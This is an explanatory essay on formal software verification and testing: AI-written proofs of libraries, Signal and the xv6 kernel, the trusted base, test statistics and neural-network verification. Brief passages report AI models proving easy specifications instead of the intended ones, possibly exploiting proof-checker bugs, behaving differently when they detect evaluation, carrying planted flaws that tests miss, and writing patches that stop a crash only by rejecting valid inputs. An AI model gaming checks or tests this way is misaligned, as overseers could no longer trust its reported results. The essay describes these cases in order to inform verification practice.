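*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write verified code, distinguishes the implementation, the specification and the proof. The text above is the implementation. A suitable specification is that for all whole numbers a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1, the program stops with a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. For a = 17 and b = 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while q goes from 0 to 3, and 17 = 3·5 + 2.

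The proof for all a and b uses the invariant that a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0 at the top of the loop.

1. **At the start**, q is 0 and r is a, so q·b + r = 0 + a = a. Since a ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 as well.
2. **Each pass preserves it.** Suppose the invariant holds and the loop continues, so r ≥ b. The pass replaces r by r − b and q by q + 1. The new value of q·b + r is (q + 1)·b + (r − b), which equals the old q·b + r and hence a. The new r is at least 0, because the old r was at least b.
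3. **When the loop ends**, the invariant still holds and r is less than b. Together these give a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b, as the specification requires.
4. **The loop does end**, because r falls by b, which is at least 1, on every pass and never drops below 0.

The first three steps replace a claim about any number of passes with three short calculations, which a machine can check. Choosing the invariant is the creative part. For example, "r is at most a" is also true on every pass, but it is too weak to prove the result in step 3.

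Only step 4 needs b ≥ 1. If b is 0, the invariant still holds, but the loop never ends. The specification must also rule out trivial solutions. If it required only that the program stop with a = q·b + r, a program could meet it by setting q to 0 and r to a and then stopping, without dividing anything.

### What proofs cost before AI

For real software, such proofs used to take years. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods. Several people shared the work, so they finished in far less time than the "twenty years" reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

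The seL4 team proved its result about the C code and assumed that the compiler would translate it correctly. The AI-assisted projects of 2026 described below instead verified *binaries*, the machine instructions that a compiler produces. These proofs are much longer, because a few lines of C become many small instructions. AI models can write proofs of this length, which few people would write by hand.

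### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest of these projects is a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs show that 239 *entry points*, the functions through which other programs use a library, do not crash on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all would be impossible.

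Many libraries already had fuzz tests, which run an entry point on many automatically generated inputs. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and then wrote the proofs. Rocq, the proof checker formerly known as Coq, checked them. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and together they total about 180 million.

An attempted proof can fail because the program has a bug, and the project found bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine lists several:

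- a counter that could fall below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory;
- a fault in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory;
- a read outside the permitted memory that depends on the order of operations on files;
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files;
- a logical error that let users get round a restriction on loading files.

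A tester who generates mostly small inputs would almost certainly never trigger the second of these. Anyone trying to prove the decoder safe has to deal with it, because the proof must cover large inputs. Claude also repaired faults it had found and wrote new proofs for the repaired versions.

Not crashing is a modest property, since a decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it. The proofs also apply only to single-threaded RISC-V programs that include all their library code in one file and run under a mathematical model of Linux. RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions that few desktop computers or phones use. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a different, more complicated version of the standard C library. The source code is largely the same, so fixing a bug found this way helps those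 users too, but the proofs don't apply to their binaries.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder that setting is. On x86, a plain C program with glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own first line as a RISC-V program with the simpler library does. One of the functions involved, which compares two strings, takes 14 instructions in the simpler library and 316 in the glibc version for the processor that the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 used. Zellic and V12 still proved a security property for every run of one such program, from loading to exit. The theorem allows the program to crash during start-up. It assumes a specific processor model and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory.

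The effort such proofs require still limits their use. Anthropic expects it to fall considerably as models improve and developers reuse parts of earlier proofs.

### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind chose a more demanding property for a single piece of software. Its system AlphaProof Code verified parts of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), which announced the work, reports a proof of over three million lines in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. Press accounts give larger totals. Tom's Hardware, for example, counts just over 1.2 million lines for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million to connect it to the machine instructions.

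The trusted part matters more to a reader than the length of the proof. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof rests on about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and describe how the machine works. The checker cannot verify that these lines match what the researchers intended, so people have to review them.

The theorems cover how two users first agree on a secret key and how their devices keep changing it, so that a thief who obtains one key cannot use it to read every earlier and later message. They apply to a version of the library compiled for 64-bit ARM processors under Linux. The proof treats the basic cryptographic operations as assumptions. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind modern encryption are hard to solve. Some guarantees are weaker than others. As Libnanews notes, the first key exchange is meant to stay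 confidential even against a future quantum computer, but the check that each user is talking to the right person still depends on an older kind of assumption.

The researchers also tested whether their specification could distinguish good code from bad. In a separate copy of the code, they restored two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long before. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove it secure, since a search can fail for many reasons. It also rules out a specification so weak that any code would meet it. Two known bugs are a small sample, however, so the test provides little evidence about mistakes in the specification that affect other kinds of fault.

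The work took four weeks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* points out that it built on earlier proofs about parts of the code by the Signal Foundation. Google has not disclosed what the work cost. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. Their theorems do not cover the rest of the app, so they would all still hold if an attacker added code there to copy messages before encryption.

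### An operating-system kernel

xv6 is a small Unix-like kernel that universities use for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified its binary, which comes from 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, in 102 days with the help of Claude. Their proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each line of source code, compared with about 23 for seL4. The researchers still did much of the design. Their instructions to the AI agents added up to about three times the length of their paper.

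A kernel is harder to verify than a library because more happens at once. xv6 runs on several processor cores that share memory, a disk writes to that memory independently, and a device can interrupt almost any instruction. The proof covers every order in which these events can occur, as well as a power failure at any moment. The researchers divided the proof into parts and gave each part exclusive ownership of some of the machine's state, such as one core's registers. Because no other part could change that state, they could reason about it without considering the rest of the machine. For memory that several cores share, the proof uses an invariant that every core must preserve.

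One of the resulting theorems is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The output depends on the kernel, the command shell and the echo program, so a fault in any of them could make the theorem false. If the user overwrites the shell's file, the theorem no longer limits what can appear on the screen, but the kernel still protects its own memory.

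These are all safety properties, and a system that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem about `echo`. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does print the text. They did not prove that every program eventually gets to run, or that one program cannot obtain another's secret data.

The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel. Although xv6 was not designed for verification, they changed little beyond fixing the bugs. Ordinary system code can therefore be fully verified, at least at this size, which is far smaller than the Linux kernel's tens of millions of lines.

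### The trusted base

A proof's *trusted base* is everything it assumes without proof. The Ethereum Foundation lists the trusted base of a proof about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The list includes the official model of RISC-V, the tools that translate this model and the program into Lean, any processing after that translation, and the theorem statements with their axioms and hypotheses. If any of these is wrong, the program may misbehave even if every step of the proof is correct.

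**The specification.** People and AI models often prove something other than what they meant to. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files OpenAI published with its mathematical papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed. The checker accepted them because it only tests whether a proof establishes the theorem stated in the file. VeriBench, a benchmark in which AI models write Lean versions of ordinary programs and theorems about them, found that the models' theorems rarely matched the intended ones. An AI model that writes both the specification and the proof can therefore succeed by proving something easy.

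Course notes from MIT call this "specification risk" and leave it to humans. In mathematics, the risk is often small because the statement is short. In September 2026, Claude wrote about 13 million lines of Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem's statement takes only one line, and a comparator tool confirmed that it matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. Software rarely has an agreed reference to compare a specification against. DeepMind's team spent most of its effort on specifications and concluded that deciding what to prove becomes the hard part once proofs are easy to produce.

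**The machine model.** A proof about a program relies on a mathematical description of the machine that runs it. The division proof above assumed whole numbers of any size, which does no harm because q and r never exceed a. The same assumption hid an error in binary search, a method that finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining part. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* (1986) used an invariant to argue that his version was correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch of Google explained that the same method, which he had used in Java's standard library, failed on lists of about a billion entries or more. The program found the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum. Bentley's argument was right for ordinary whole numbers, but in a very long list the sum exceeded the largest number the Java variable could hold and became negative.

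Machine models for real processors are far larger, and they contain mistakes too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model and another in the tool that translates it into Lean. The Ethereum Foundation lists both the model and that kind of translation among the things to trust. The bugs may not have affected the Foundation's proof, but they show that even an official model can be wrong.

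A model can also be accurate for some machines and wrong for others. The xv6 proof assumes that each core's writes to shared memory take effect in the order the core made them. Some processors work this way, but the RISC-V standard also allows processors that reorder writes, and the theorem does not apply to those.

Many proofs are about a model or source text that differs from the program that runs. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype for proving which language model produced a reply, has two programs that check its evidence. One, written in Lean, is slow but has been proved to accept only valid evidence. The other, written in C++ for daily use, has agreed with the first on every test, which is weaker than a proof that they always agree. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the team will not promise that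 its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all match.

Bugs often come from unproved code around a proved core. In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were in the unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the operating system, and others were in specifications and verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

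Verifying the binary removes the compiler from the trusted base, because the proof is about the compiler's output. If a compiler mistake makes the binary violate the specification, no valid proof that the binary meets the specification can exist. The xv6 project trusts neither the compiler nor the other tools that built the kernel.

A bug in the proof checker can be worse than any other, because a checker that accepts one contradiction will accept a proof of anything. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a bug in Lean briefly let through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is still open, in the summer of 2026. An AI model that searches for anything the checker will accept may find such a bug without any human intending it.

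Designers reduce this risk by keeping the *kernel*, the part of the checker that must be right, very small. Other parts of Lean may help construct a proof, but the kernel checks the result. Programmers have also written several kernels independently and in different languages, so they are unlikely to all share a bug, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Six checkers have accepted the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

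A proof that the kernel correctly follows its rules would help further, but confidence that the rules are consistent would still have to come from outside those rules, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Proving a program correct does not prevent the chip it runs on from failing. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could repeatedly read rows of a memory chip and thereby change bits in neighbouring rows that it had no permission to write to. Models in which memory keeps whatever a program stores there omit this electrical disturbance, known as Rowhammer. A proof of memory protection in such a model can therefore be correct even though an attacker can get round the protection on a real machine.

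### Should anyone call software "formally verified"?

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people instead name the properties they verified and list what they trusted. He compares a proof with a bug report, which claims that one bad run exists and which a reader can check by repeating that run. A proof makes a claim about all runs, and it depends on definitions and models that are much harder for an outsider to check. One mistake in these can undermine the whole result.

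He thinks AI has made the problem more urgent. When a proof took years, specialists reviewed its specification, other teams built on it, and the researchers' reputations depended on whether it was worthwhile. He points out that even with this scrutiny, systems such as seL4 and the CompCert compiler had bugs. He estimates that AI has increased the amount of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and most of it will never be examined as closely. Moving to binaries helps, he thinks, but still requires trusting models of the processor and Linux.

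Companies that sell or use verification reply that a proof greatly reduces what people have to examine. Leip argues that nobody needs to read the proofs, however long, and that the parts people must still check are either much smaller or shared between many projects. Once several teams rely on the same processor model, each benefits when another finds a mistake in it. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded a verification company, expects the methods that recently settled famous mathematical conjectures to work for software too. These people have a stake in the technology, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

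Tests of CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, give some independent evidence that proof prevents errors. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that randomly generated programs had exposed wrong translations in every C compiler they tested. CompCert's came from a part that its developers had not verified. The researchers also found that its machine model lacked a limit on the size of a number inside certain instructions, but this caused no silent errors because another program rejected the faulty instructions. After the developers fixed the unverified part, the researchers found no more wrong translations in about six years of processor time. The verified part had none of the errors that they found in the corresponding parts of other compilers.

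This evidence and the Washington study both suggest that a careful proof removes most bugs from the part it covers, so the remaining ones are mainly in the trusted base. This supports both the companies' case for using proofs and Keles's demand that they list what they trusted, since reviewers should look there for the remaining bugs. But both studies examined systems whose specifications experts had written over years, so they don't show that a specification written by an AI model in an afternoon deserves the same confidence.

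The Anthropic and Theorem project proved that 239 entry points do not crash on inputs under 64 MB when run as single-threaded RISC-V programs in a model of Linux. A buyer who sees only the label "123 formally verified libraries" might wrongly expect every function to return correct results on an ordinary laptop.

For some software, even a careful list of properties leaves out much of what users care about. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state exactly what an engine must do, but a good seat depends on guidelines, taste and what drivers ask for. A developer can prove that a payment page never charges a customer twice, but still has to watch people use the page to learn whether they understand what they are paying for.

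## What a clean test record shows

Most software has no machine-checked proof, and the usual evidence that it works is a record of tests. One failed test refutes a safety claim, but no finite number of passed tests proves it when the possible inputs are unlimited. Passed tests can still support a weaker claim about how often the program fails in use, if the tests resemble that use and the tester can recognise a failure.

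### Two programs with the same test record

A tester who looks only at inputs and outputs treats the program as a *black box*. Suppose the tester follows a fixed method, which may choose each input based on earlier results, and approves a correct program after n clean tests. A faulty program could match the correct one on every input except one, which can be any input the tester did not try. The tester would try the same inputs on the faulty program, see the same outputs and approve it too.

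If the tester chooses inputs at random, nobody can hide a fault where the tests are certain to miss it, but the chance of finding it may still be tiny. The multiplier that Dijkstra considered had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs. If it gave a wrong answer for only one of them, a million random tests would have about a one in 18 billion chance of including that input.

Trail of Bits' *Hybrid fuzzing* (2022) gives an example from blockchain code. A function takes a 128-bit integer x and fails if x divided by 4, rounded towards zero, equals −20. Only four of the 2¹²⁸ possible inputs trigger the fault: −80, −81, −82 and −83. The firm's fuzzer, Echidna, found no failure, though anyone who reads the code can work out a failing input in seconds. *Symbolic execution* automates that reasoning by treating x as an unknown and solving the program's conditions for it, so Trail of Bits combined it with Echidna.

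Echidna's log showed that the failing line had never run, which was a useful warning. But a line can run in every test and still contain a fault. For example, 1/(x + 7) works for every whole number x except −7.

Engineers in other fields can often test a few extreme cases and infer that milder ones are safe. For example, a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events, which need not be the most stressful ones.

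### The rule of three

Passing many random tests is evidence that a program rarely fails. Let p be the probability that it fails on an input drawn at random from those it will receive in use. It passes one such test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the chance of passing 1,000 tests would be about one in 23,000, so a clean record of that length makes a failure rate as high as 1% hard to believe.

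Statisticians commonly draw the line at a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the condition becomes p ≥ 3/n. A program with a failure probability above 3/n would therefore pass all n tests at most one time in twenty. After a clean record, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

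After 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A service with that failure rate that people use a million times a day would fail 3,000 times a day, and it would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

The formula does not include the size of the input space. A thousand tests support the same claim whether the program has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs or infinitely many, because the claim is about the share of uses that fail. The upper limit on that share never reaches zero, so the tests cannot rule out a rare fault. Statistical certificates for neural networks use the same kind of calculation.

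The 95% means that a tester who applies this rule to programs with p above 3/n will wrongly approve at most one in twenty of them. It is not the probability that a particular program is good, which also depends on how good such programs usually are.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of tests. At a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of t clean hours is e^(−λt), so a clean record supports a rate below about 3/t. To support a rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours, a tester needs about 3 billion clean hours, or 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once reduces this to 340 years.

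Civil aviation uses this target for catastrophic failures, although the guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite excludes software faults from the figure. The target is less extreme than it sounds, because they note that if 1,000 aircraft flew for 30 years, a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A single copy of software that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

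They also examined whether developers could get around the problem by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on less than 0.1% with six removed. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take more than 300,000 years at ten tests per second. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

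Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that casts doubt on this independence. When 27 versions of a program were run on a million inputs, they had far more shared failures than independence would predict. Confirming independence for a very reliable system would take as long as testing the whole system. If two versions failed together once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure.

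Testing is more practical for systems that rarely have to act, because the amount of testing needed depends on the number of demands. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Few flight controls work so slowly, but an emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor acts only when something else has gone wrong. According to Littlewood and Strigini, under British guidelines of the time, no one could assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for such software. Supporting that figure takes about 30,000 clean tests, which is feasible.

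In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common belief that they had earlier set a fixed numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the cost of testing. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was accurate and whether the results were judged correctly.

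Regulators have often certified software based on how developers built it, without asking for a failure rate. Some engineers defended this on the grounds that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because even a calculation that gives little ground for confidence is useful to whoever has to decide whether to deploy the system. They seem right, since a certificate based on good practice may be the best evidence available but does not establish the failure rate.

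### Adding other evidence

Bayesian statistics gives a way to combine tests with other evidence. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revises it in the light of the tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who begins with no knowledge of the rate. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failure, this assessor's probability that it will run for another t hours is

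t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again. To have an even chance of 10⁹ more failure-free hours, it must already have run for 10⁹ hours without failure.

A good record on earlier projects provides limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded on all ten previous projects and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it will succeed on the eleventh is 11/12.

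A stronger prior helps much more, but nobody can justify a precise probability for every possible failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore ask the assessor only for beliefs that the evidence supports, then report the worst result across all priors that fit those beliefs.

Suppose, for example, that a proof gives an assessor 90% confidence that a program has no faults, and the program then handles k demands without failure. The other 10% covers the possibility that it has some unknown failure probability. Let u be the chance that such a faulty program passes k tests. The probability that the next k demands also go well is

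(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u).

The chance of surviving the next k demands is lowest, at 97%, when u is about 0.49, because more failure-prone programs would probably have failed already and less failure-prone ones would probably survive the next k demands too. Without the initial confidence, the chance was 50%.

Most of this improvement comes from the initial 90%, which testing did not provide. To justify that figure, the assessor would need to know how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting this evidence.

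### When the formula does not apply

The 3/n limit assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the program does not change afterwards. It can be badly wrong if any of these assumptions fails.

Each camera frame from a car journey looks much like the last, so a thousand consecutive frames are not a thousand independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

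The failure probability p also depends on the setting in which a program is used. The faulty binary search in Java's standard library, for example, failed only on very long lists. A tester who sampled the lists that most people used would have found a very low p. That figure would have been correct for those people but useless to a company with a list of two billion entries.

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. In the blockchain example, p is about 10⁻³⁸ if every input is equally likely, so ordinary users would never trigger the fault, but someone who has read the code can enter −80 on the first attempt. When a system has attackers, its security depends on whether any bad input exists and how hard it is to find, which p does not measure.

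A repair made after testing can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except by running the repaired version for a long time. Passing the old tests is weak evidence, since the developers made the change in order to pass them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point to newer methods that carry over some of the earlier evidence, but only if the assessor has reason to believe that the change was an improvement. A company that retrains a model needs such a reason before it cites the old model's test results as evidence for the new one.

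Finally, a system may behave differently when it detects a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully ran the emissions controls only during those tests. A language model may also respond to signs that a prompt comes from an evaluation. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference, because they all sample the system's behaviour under test. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant certain flaws that no efficient test of its behaviour will find.

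### Knowing the right answer

Every test needs an *oracle*, a way to determine whether the result was right. For the division program in the previous section, multiplying back is enough. For a weather forecast or a legal summary, checking the result may take longer than producing it. Butler and Finelli noted that judging the answers could make testing much slower than real use.

Fuzzing avoids most of this work by checking only whether the program crashed, but many serious faults never cause a crash. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports on NOVA, a Palo Alto Networks system that found 14,090 vulnerabilities by reading the source code of 3,915 open-source projects. Only 8% were of kinds that fuzzers handle well. The others included missing authorization checks, where a program verifies who a user is but not what that user may do.

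A clean test record also supports a weaker claim when the oracle misses failures. If the oracle detects only a tenth of all failures, 1,000 clean tests support a failure rate below 3% instead of 0.3%. If it cannot detect some kind of failure, the tests give no information about that kind.

A clean test record can also mislead people about repairs. Researchers at Northwestern University asked AI coding agents to fix 112 real security bugs. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), the newest of three Claude models stopped the crash in about 90% of cases, but its patches passed the tests the projects' maintainers wrote for their own fixes in only about 61%. One patch for the PHP language stopped a crash by rejecting every unusual input, including calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

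When nobody knows the exact answer, a tester can check a property that any right answer must have. For example, compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original. This is called *property-based testing*. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that infers such properties from Python code and its documentation and then tests them. A property may still be too weak. For example, a "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged passes the compression test. A tester can also compare two independently written programs, but the Knight and Leveson experiment shows that programmers often make mistakes on the same inputs.

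Whether a system acted correctly sometimes depends on what would have happened if it had acted differently. If a car's safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use recorded data to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so the analysts' verdict depends on the simulation. If the log records failures without separating needless braking from missed hazards, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

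### A study of 21 logic bugs

A *logic bug* is a violation of a rule, often unwritten, that a program ought to follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using a language model to find such bugs. The test set contained 21 bugs from widely used projects: nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli.

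As Help Net Security describes, the model received the source code from before the repair. It had three attempts at each bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. An input counted as a success if the old and repaired versions gave different results on it, so the repaired version served as the oracle. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the bug violated. These were the results for the model Claude Mythos 5:

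| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review, in which the model reads the code and tests its suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof, in which the model tries to argue that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 2 |

In the last case, the model had spotted 13 bugs while reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

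Most of the difficulty for a model that could read the code was in working out the rule. Once it had done that, it nearly always found an input that violated the rule. This also helps explain how Anthropic's proofs for open-source libraries exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, since a proof has to start from an explicit rule.

Fuzzing did badly even with the rule, but results depend on how the fuzzer uses the rule. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system in which a language model writes rules into the program as checks, and the fuzzer favours inputs that come closer to violating them. On two other collections of bugs, this system found between 34% and 370% more bugs than leading AI agents. The collections differ too much to show which approach is better in general.

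Some of the models may have remembered the bugs. When asked about them without seeing the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed since. Memory does not explain all the results, though, because Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs by code review without the rule, including five of the nine that no model had recognised.

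Somebody had already found all 21 bugs, so a score of 15 does not mean that the model finds 71% of the logic bugs in a program, since nobody knows how many there are. The same trials turned up another 316 bugs in the old versions of these four projects, 127 of which were neither fixed nor known to the maintainers.

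## Verifying a neural network that computes its answer in one pass

A neural network is a program whose numerical parameters come from training rather than a programmer. The simplest kind, a *feed-forward* network, passes its input once through a fixed sequence of layers. It has no loops and does the same amount of arithmetic on every input, so it always halts, and the halting problem doesn't limit its verification. Verification is still hard because a proof can take a lot of computation and it is difficult to specify what the network should do.

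Each layer consists of *units*. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies an *activation function* to the sum. The weights and constants are the network's *parameters*. In a *ReLU network*, the activation function leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

### A proof for three units

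A verifier usually checks whether the network's output satisfies a given condition for every input in a given region. The region might be a range of sensor readings, or all pictures that differ from a given picture by at most a small amount in each pixel. The verifier looks for an input in the region whose output violates the condition, and the condition holds if none exists.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a network with three ReLU units that returns the larger of two numbers x and y:

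ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The cheapest method is interval analysis, as for ordinary programs:

1. x − y lies in [−1, 1], so the first unit's output lies in [0, 1].
2. y lies in [0, 1], so the second unit's output does too.
3. −y lies in [−1, 0], so the third unit outputs 0.
4. The network's output therefore lies in [0, 2].

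This is correct but too loose. The first unit can output 1 only if y is 0, and the second only if y is 1, but the intervals do not record that both depend on y.

A verifier can get a tighter bound by keeping each unit's output as a formula in x and y. In this region the second unit always outputs y and the third always outputs 0. Only the first can be either on or off. Its input, z = x − y, lies between −1 and 1, and in that range ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The network's output is therefore at most (x − y + 1)/2 + y, which equals (x + y + 1)/2 and is at most 1.5. This bound is still too loose to complete the proof.

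The verifier now splits on the first unit:

- If the unit is on, x is at least y and the unit outputs x − y. The network's output is (x − y) + y = x, which is at most 1.
- If the unit is off, it outputs 0. The network's output is y, which is at most 1.

These two cases cover the whole region, so the proof is complete.

Splitting can also reveal a violation. Bollig gives a second network with the same layout but less obvious weights:

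0.24·ReLU(0.33x + 0.2y) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x + 1.13y) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x − 1.03y) + 0.07

The network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it seems to approximate the larger number. Suppose we want to verify that its output is always within 0.1 of the larger number when both inputs lie between 0 and 10. The first unit is never off in this region, and the other two are never both off unless x and y are both 0, which leaves three cases. In the two cases where the second unit is on, the error lies between −0.006 and 0.07. When the second unit is off, the output is 1.0783x − 0.9511y + 0.07, which violates the condition at x = 10 and y = 0, where it equals 10.853. Random tests would soon have found a violation too, since about 4% of the region violates the condition, but they could not have proved that the network meets it wherever the second unit is on.

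### Exponentially many cases

If n units can each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns to check. For any one pattern, the network is a linear formula, and linear inequalities describe the inputs that produce the pattern. Standard linear programming methods can then quickly find a violation or show that the pattern has none. Verifying a ReLU network against linear conditions is therefore decidable, because the number of patterns is finite, but there may be far too many to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of small networks called ACAS Xu, which advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

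Verifiers rarely need to check all these cases. Many units stay on or off throughout the region, like the second and third units in the first example, and a loose bound is often enough to settle a whole group of patterns. The leading tools therefore compute linear bounds first, split on a unit only if the bounds are too loose, and repeat the process on each half.

How hard a network is to verify depends on how it is written as well as on what it computes. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that units that were always on or always off can be either, depending on the input. The new network computes the same function but is harder to verify.

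### Why no fast method is likely

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues argued that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the conclusion but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

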